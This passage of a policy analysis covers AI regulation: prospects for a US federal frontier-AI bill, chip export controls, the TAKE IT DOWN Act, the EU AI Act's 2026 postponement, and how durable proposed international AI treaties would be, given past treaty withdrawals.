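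A floor removes much of industry's reason to support the bill. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the "real question" was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A floor would not create one, because any state could add a stricter rule. At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections. A federal law could then serve as a common standard in practice, with courts settling only direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

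Courts would still have to decide which of two laws was more protective, which may be difficult. SB 315 covers some companies with more than $500 million in revenue that spend too little on AI to count as large developers under the federal bill. The federal bill covers companies with less revenue and adds the verification organisations. Judges might reach different results depending on whether they compared the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

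### The votes in the next Congress

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress as a result of the November 2026 elections. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, with three House seats unaccounted for.

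| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | At least 259 of 435 | 56 of 100 |
| Republican votes needed to pass a bill, if all Democrats support it | None | 4, to end debate |
| Republican votes needed to override a veto, if all Democrats support it | 28 to 31 | 11 |

House Democrats could pass Trahan's version even if 41 of their own members opposed it. Passing it in the Senate would be harder, and overriding a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house, would be harder still. Only three of the bill's original sponsors were Republicans, and an override in the House would need about 30 Republican votes.

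Trump has not had to decide on the FRONTIER Act, but in March 2026 he asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Floor preemption would do nearly the opposite. To get his signature, a bill would probably have to restrict state law more than Trahan's outline does, and it would lose Democratic votes as a result.

Democrats also disagree about how strict a federal law should be. Crowell & Moring describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Lieu plans to push for a law requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, won a House seat in November and wants independently verified safety standards. Each stricter requirement makes it harder to find the four Republican senators needed to pass a bill.

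Public support for regulation has not yet overcome these obstacles. A survey cited by Hendrix found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the question did not cover the choice between federal and state rules, which has divided the bill's supporters.

If the bill did pass, the same numbers would make it hard to repeal. If every Democrat opposed repeal and every Republican supported it, Republicans would need to gain 16 of the Democrats' 56 Senate seats to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Only about a third of the Senate is up for election every two years, so a change that large would probably take several elections. Repeal would be easier if the Senate abolished the 60-vote rule, which a majority can do. Opponents could also try to cut the law's funding through the annual spending bills without repealing it.

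### Chip export controls

Congress has also tried to limit by statute the president's discretion over AI chip exports. American law lets the Commerce Department decide which advanced chips need an export licence and which buyers receive one. This let the department abandon the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without a vote in Congress. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for the change for months.

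Licensing records released by a House committee chairman in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba half as many. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department tightened controls with an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

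Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Support grew in November after The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, of working for China. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both backed adding chip restrictions to the bill.

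The defence bill had not become law at the start of December. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then began work on a joint text (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). In November lawmakers were still circulating different versions of the chip language.

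Supporters who use the annual defence policy bill don't have to win a separate vote on chips, and a president who objects would have to veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him with large majorities in both houses. Negotiators can still drop any provision that threatens the larger bill. In 2025, House leaders tried and failed to use that year's defence bill to override state AI laws.

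Under a statutory ban, the president could no longer approve such sales by changing licensing policy. Enforcement would probably remain with the Commerce Department, which has to find out where chips go. The Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the department handed the case to the Justice Department, after Nvidia's lawyers had made contact. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A future administration could leave the ban in place but investigate few violations.

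### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress can pass an AI statute quickly when the subject is narrow. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

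The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in December 2024. It had almost no opponents, but it failed because the House ran out of time to vote on it before that Congress ended.

Agreement was easier to reach on this bill than on frontier safety for several reasons. The harm had already happened to identifiable people, including teenage girls who told Congress what had happened to them, while the FRONTIER Act deals mainly with disasters that may never occur. Conservatives and liberals could support the bill for their own reasons, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Large technology companies also backed it, since removing particular images on request did not threaten their main business. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce the removal duty, so Congress did not need to create a new agency.

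The act also avoided the dispute over state law. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and Congress did not include a clause displacing them. Civil liberties groups objected that the 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material, but they persuaded very few members of Congress.

Part of the FRONTIER Act might attract similar agreement. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large AI developers and safety advocates. A bill containing only those duties, with no preemption clause, would avoid the question that has divided Trahan and Obernolte. It would also offer the industry less, because developers that already have to follow three state laws would gain little from a federal one that left them in place.

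## The EU AI Act and its amendment in 2026

The European Union has a broad AI statute of a kind that Congress has not passed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties were to begin later, in stages. In July 2026, less than a week before the largest stage was due to take effect, the EU postponed the heaviest duties by 12 to 16 months and kept most of the others on schedule.

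### The original timetable

The AI Act bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

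Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

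The original text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), staggered the start dates. The bans began on 2 February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Most other duties, including those for Annex III systems, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2027.

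The delay gave standards bodies time to write technical standards and national governments time to appoint regulators. It also meant the high-risk duties would begin two years after the Parliament that passed the Act left office.

### How the EU amends a regulation

The AI Act is a *regulation*, a type of EU law that applies directly in all 27 member states. Amending or repealing it requires the same procedure as passing it. The Commission makes a proposal, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then agree on the same text. In the Council, at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population must support it.

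Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot write one, so a Commission that wants to keep a law can usually prevent its repeal. No single official can veto legislation as an American president can. A new national government that dislikes the Act has only one vote in the Council, and its country remains bound by the Act unless it leaves the EU. Member states also hold their elections in different years, so no single election can replace everyone who must agree to a repeal.

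The Commission can change some details by itself. For example, it can alter the 10^25 threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release, reports ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence.

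The Commission argued mainly that companies could not yet comply properly. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards for meeting the high-risk duties, and some governments had not set up supervisory authorities. The Commission estimated savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the technology trade group that also wants Congress to override state AI laws, welcomed the delay but also wanted the EU to raise the "outdated" compute threshold (Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025)). Parliament and the Council did not change the threshold.

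Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that the changes would hurt consumers. He said a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing that AI was involved.

Another objection was that companies could avoid the Act's high-risk duties by launching systems during the delay. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company that released a hiring tool in 2027 could keep selling the same version after the duties began without meeting them. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this rewarded companies for launching their riskiest systems early.

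The original Act already contained this exemption, but moving the start date extended it to Annex III systems released during the additional 16 months. A system loses the exemption if it changes significantly, and companies often redesign AI products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change. For other systems that stay the same, the postponement may be permanent.

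Companies had a reasonable case for delay, since it is expensive to prepare for compliance checks before anyone has settled what will be checked. The law was changed because the necessary standards and authorities were not in place, which was largely the responsibility of public bodies and the standards organisations they had commissioned.

Parliament and the Council rejected the part of the proposal that left the start date open and let the Commission move it according to how ready the standards were, and the final law sets fixed dates instead. CADE criticised the open start date as a new source of uncertainty.

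Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about the regulated products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached one on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

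If the negotiators had missed the 2 August deadline, the Annex III duties would have begun as planned. Supporters of the original dates therefore needed to block the amendment only in the Parliament or the Council, but they lacked the votes in either.

The amendment took less than eight months from proposal to signature, while the original Act took more than three years. The original negotiation had more to settle, including rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added after the Commission's proposal. The amendment mostly changed dates, and the August deadline pushed both institutions to finish quickly.

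### What moved and what stayed

The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table compares its dates with the original ones.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Still in force, but weaker |
| Article 5, banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
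| Articles 53 and 55, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 101, fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Article 50, telling people about AI and labelling its output | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Chapter III, high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
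| Chapter III, high-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 57, national test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as they did under the original Act (Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

The new bans cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to systems designed for this purpose and to those that can foreseeably be used for it and lack adequate safeguards. The bans followed a scandal over such images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The Commission had already proposed the Omnibus to relax the Act when it opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, and reopening the statute gave legislators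 a chance to add the bans.

The amendment did more than postpone duties. It removed machinery from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to machinery in the meantime. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The office also gained powers to inspect company premises and impose daily penalties.

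### Duties that have not begun

Legislators can postpone a duty more easily before it begins. Companies that have not started to comply save the whole cost for as long as the delay lasts, while those that have already paid save little and may lose out to competitors that have spent nothing. Regulators are also less likely to defend a duty when they have not yet hired anyone to enforce it. Gaikwad and colleagues put laws at this stage in a separate category, "enacted but not yet applicable". Colorado's legislature likewise postponed and then replaced its AI law before the main duties had begun.

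Much of the Omnibus fits this pattern. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendment did not suspend or defer any duty that already applied. It postponed the high-risk duties before they began to apply.

The EU weakened the duty on AI literacy even though it had applied since February 2025. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. According to the amending law, the old duty was a burden, especially for smaller firms. Companies that had already trained their employees had little reason to defend the old duty, because a rival that skipped the training gained only a small advantage.

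The labelling rules and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models had not begun either, but both started on 2 August 2026, with only a four-month concession for older generators. The duties those powers enforce had applied for a year, and developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed a voluntary code on how to meet them. A delay would have mainly helped companies that had done less to comply. The Commission's code of practice on labelling had more than 180 signatories when enforcement began.

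The standards for the high-risk duties were unfinished. The duties also apply to companies in many industries, including European manufacturers, while the rules for the most advanced models affect a few developers, most of them American. The missing standards and wider opposition may therefore help explain the postponement, along with the fact that the duties had not yet begun. One amendment is not enough to separate these causes. They also reinforce one another, because a long wait before duties begin gives public bodies time to fall behind and opponents time to organise.

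The new dates could slip for the same reason. The amending law directs the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies can make the same argument for another postponement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days earlier, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, which now also have tools for receiving complaints and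 whistleblower reports (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent testing and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

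The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, a duty already a year old, and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to be prepared.

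Politics will affect how firmly the Commission uses its powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Before AI Act enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

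The Commission could give in to American pressure without asking Parliament or the Council to change the Act. It could open fewer investigations, accept weaker promises from developers or leave the evaluation unit small. Changing the text or dates of the duties on general-purpose models requires amending the Act, but the Commission decides how actively to enforce those duties.

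## Treaty withdrawal and the proposed treaties on AI

A government can withdraw from most treaties by giving notice and waiting a few months, whereas an EU member state can free itself from the AI Act on its own only by leaving the Union. No treaty yet limits how companies train frontier models, so the best evidence on how long such a limit would last comes from treaties on weapons and the environment.

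### The law of leaving a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out when a state may leave a treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept most of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in whatever way that treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it needed the consent of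 every other party. North Korea later resumed filing reports under the covenant.

Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. A state that caused the change by breaking the treaty cannot rely on the article. The International Court of Justice has read the article narrowly. In 1997 it refused to let Hungary leave a 1977 agreement to build dams on the Danube, although communism had since collapsed and environmental knowledge had advanced.

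In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how an AI treaty should end, Finke (2026) suggests that article 62 might be satisfied if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members. The argument would probably fail, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty would foresee that outsiders might catch up.

Since the default rules are strict, most modern treaties include their own withdrawal clause. Many arms-control treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give a reason, but it decides for itself whether that reason is good enough. Environmental treaties usually require no reason. Notice periods commonly run from three months to a year, and the departing state remains bound until the period ends.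 Under article 44, it must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty or the other parties allow it to drop individual clauses.

### Four treaties that states left or suspended

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003; other states dispute that it was valid |
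| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | One year, but not in the first three years | The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 without withdrawing; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against long-range missiles. Finke considers it similar to an AI agreement, because both sides limited a future technology and gave up a possible military advantage. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty, saying it kept his government from protecting Americans against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. Russia still responded, the day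 after the treaty ended, by announcing that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

North Korea first gave notice under the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors it had expelled less than two weeks earlier. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still treats North Korea as violating the treaty. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but the country kept its weapons. The dispute over whether North Korea is still a party has therefore made little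 practical difference to its weapons programme.

The Paris Agreement's waiting period delayed the first US withdrawal. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but he could not give formal notice until November 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was outside the agreement for 107 days. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the waiting period had expired, so his second withdrawal took one year.

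Parties to the Paris Agreement have not always complied with it either. They were supposed to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. It had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can suspend a treaty if the treaty permits it, if all parties agree, or in some cases if another party has committed a material breach. Russia suspended New START and accused the United States of failing to comply with it. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

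By suspending New START instead of leaving it, Russia could refuse inspections and stop sharing data while promising to respect the limits on warheads, and it could return without negotiating a new treaty. The treaty stayed formally in force for three more years, but neither side could use its inspections and data exchanges to check the other's numbers. An AI treaty with inspections of data centres could lose most of its practical value in the same way.

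No withdrawal clause stopped any of these governments from leaving. The Paris Agreement's clause came closest, because it delayed the first American exit until voters had elected a president who wanted to reverse it.

### Why the Montreal Protocol held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is about as easy to leave as the Paris Agreement. After four years, a state can withdraw on one year's notice without giving a reason. Nearly every country has joined, and none has left.

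One explanation is that leaving would be expensive. The protocol bars its members from trading the restricted chemicals with countries outside it, so a state that withdrew would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries would also lose access to a fund that helps pay for their switch to other chemicals. The protocol also gave them later deadlines, which made joining cheaper.

Industry had little reason to campaign for withdrawal. A small number of companies produced most CFCs, and the largest, including DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Once manufacturers had rebuilt their factories for the new chemicals, returning to the old ones would have helped their competitors more than themselves.

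The protocol was also easy to update. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change binds every member without further ratification. This let governments start with modest cuts in 1987 and speed them up as the science improved and substitutes became cheaper. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

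The Montreal Protocol survived at least one serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, emissions fell again, and China remained a member throughout.

Parts of the Montreal Protocol's approach could work for AI. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so members of a treaty could refuse to supply a country that left. But a state that broke a limit on AI training might expect a large military or economic advantage, whereas a state that went back to CFCs would have gained little beyond cheaper refrigerants. Companies also have nothing obvious to sell in place of more capable models. To be equally effective, a trade ban would have to impose a far higher cost than the Montreal Protocol's.

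### Who can withdraw the United States

*Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to settling whether a president can leave a treaty without the Senate's approval. President Carter had given one year's notice, as the treaty allowed, that the United States would leave its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or Congress.

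The Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that judges should not answer. A fifth, Justice Lewis Powell, thought the lawsuit was premature because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. Carter's withdrawal therefore went ahead. A federal judge relied partly on *Goldwater* in 2002 when he dismissed a lawsuit by 32 House members over the ABM Treaty. Presidents have since treated the question as settled, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

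Congress has tried to restrict this power for one treaty. The defence authorisation act that President Biden signed in December 2023 forbids the president to suspend or leave the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, unless two-thirds of the Senate votes for it or Congress passes an act allowing it. The provision also bars the government from spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal. Its sponsors were Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state.

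No court has ruled on the NATO restriction, and whether it is valid is uncertain. In 2020 the Justice Department argued that Congress could not even make the president wait 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over its members' territory, because withdrawal was the president's exclusive power. But under Justice Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*, presidential power is weakest when the president defies a statute, as a president who broke the NATO restriction would. Breaking it would also create the direct conflict between Congress and the president that Powell had found missing in *Goldwater*. A court might still dismiss the case if nobody could show the personal injury that federal lawsuits require.

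On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to withdraw the United States from 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties. The list includes the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992. It also includes the Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe. The Council, a human rights organisation, drafted the AI convention described below.

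Despite the memorandum, the United States will remain a party to the climate convention until at least January 2027, because withdrawal takes effect a year after the United Nations receives written notice. Congress had not restricted withdrawal from the convention as it had for NATO, and under *Goldwater*, opponents have little chance of stopping the withdrawal in court.

Leaving the climate convention also makes it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, which only parties to the convention can join. Biden could rejoin Paris with a signature because President Obama had entered it as an executive agreement. A future president would first have to rejoin the convention. The law professor Jean Galbraith has argued that the Senate's original approval would still be enough to rejoin, but no president has tested this. If she is wrong, the Senate would have to approve the convention again.

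The American government could leave an AI treaty the same way. Congress could add a provision like the NATO one to the statute that puts the treaty into effect at home. Judges might not enforce the provision, but a president would at least have to break a law and risk a lawsuit to leave.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The treaty closest to taking effect is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is also open to countries outside Europe.

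Under the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the main duties fall on governments. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with these values. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision. Each party must set up an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

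The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". It can change this choice at any time. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

The convention would do little to limit the development of frontier models. It does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. National defence is outside its scope, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It sets no compute threshold, gives no international body a right to inspect companies and provides no penalties. Parties that disagree about what it requires must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

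The convention is not yet in force. It will take effect about three months after it receives five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the European Union, on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so at least three of the four more ratifications needed must come from countries that are.

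European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. If the EU repealed the Act, it would still owe the other parties some protection against the same risks once the convention was in force. But the convention does not require the Act's particular rules, so it would not have stopped the EU from postponing the high-risk duties in July 2026.

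A party can leave the convention at any time without giving a reason. Its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so leaving takes at most four months. The United States signed under Biden but has not ratified, so it would not need to go through this process. A country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose only until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

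### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have no treaty on it. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the latter simply an AI dialogue.

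A dialogue of this kind commits the two governments only to talking. It doesn't limit training, require a company to report anything or let either country inspect the other's data centres. Either side can end it without notice by declining to attend the next meeting. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement isn't binding either, and the two governments reported it only in separate accounts of the meeting. Such contacts could still help in an emergency, and officials who have met before may find it easier to negotiate a treaty later.

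### Two designs for a treaty on advanced AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI systems far more capable than humans, have drafted the kind of treaty that the dialogue lacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text and a commentary. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Finke recommends how a treaty limiting training computation should expire and how states should be able to leave it, but does not offer a full text.

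| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training runs above 10^24 operations; monitoring from 10^22; bans on some research | A cap on training computation, at a level left open |
| Members | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to all states | NATO members and China |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
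| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties of a state that leaves | Hand over or disable its large AI chip clusters | None specified |

Scher and colleagues begin article XV of their draft with the usual arms-control language on extraordinary events and add a condition that they say goes beyond historical withdrawal clauses. During the 12 months, the departing state must remove all "covered chip clusters" and equipment for making advanced chips from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable, under international supervision. A covered cluster is anything larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A country that left would therefore give up nearly all its capacity to train or run large models.

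Article XII of the draft allows members to take "protective actions" against any state that is trying to build superintelligence, including one that has withdrawn from the treaty. These actions can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

The chip clause seems unlikely to work against the United States or China. A government that believes its supreme interests are at stake would probably not surrender the technology at issue, and other states would have to threaten a nuclear power to force it to. The two countries would also be the first members of the council that supervises the removal of chips, so one of them might be supervising the removal of its own. An American president would need a statute allowing the government to take chips from private companies, and the government would probably have to compensate them. The clause is more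 credible against a smaller country that depends on imported chips.

Scher and colleagues recognise that withdrawal is difficult to deter and mention stronger ways to discourage it. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. These methods would not depend on the departing state's cooperation, as a promise to hand over chips does, but they require more trust or better technology at the start.

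Finke would instead let the treaty end by default. During the first five years, a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

As with the sunset clause in the Great American AI Act draft, opponents could let the treaty lapse by withholding their agreement to renew it, so it might be weakest just when AI had become more dangerous. Finke acknowledges that companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the final months preparing a rapid expansion, and that lobbyists can organise around the renewal date. A five-year term would always include an American presidential election, so the president who had to decide on renewal might not be the one who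 signed.

In return, the parties could correct a mistake without anyone withdrawing. Computation is only a rough measure of danger, and five years of observation might show that a cap on it was too strict, too loose or aimed at the wrong thing. Scher and colleagues would therefore let a technical body adjust definitions and thresholds, subject to a veto by the council. This is faster than negotiating a new treaty, but most members would have little say, since amendments need only the council's consensus.

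### Are four months the right notice period?

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how quickly a rival could build a data centre. He imagines that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a facility. A member that wanted to stay ahead would have to be free of the limit before the facility was ready. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, falling at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements.

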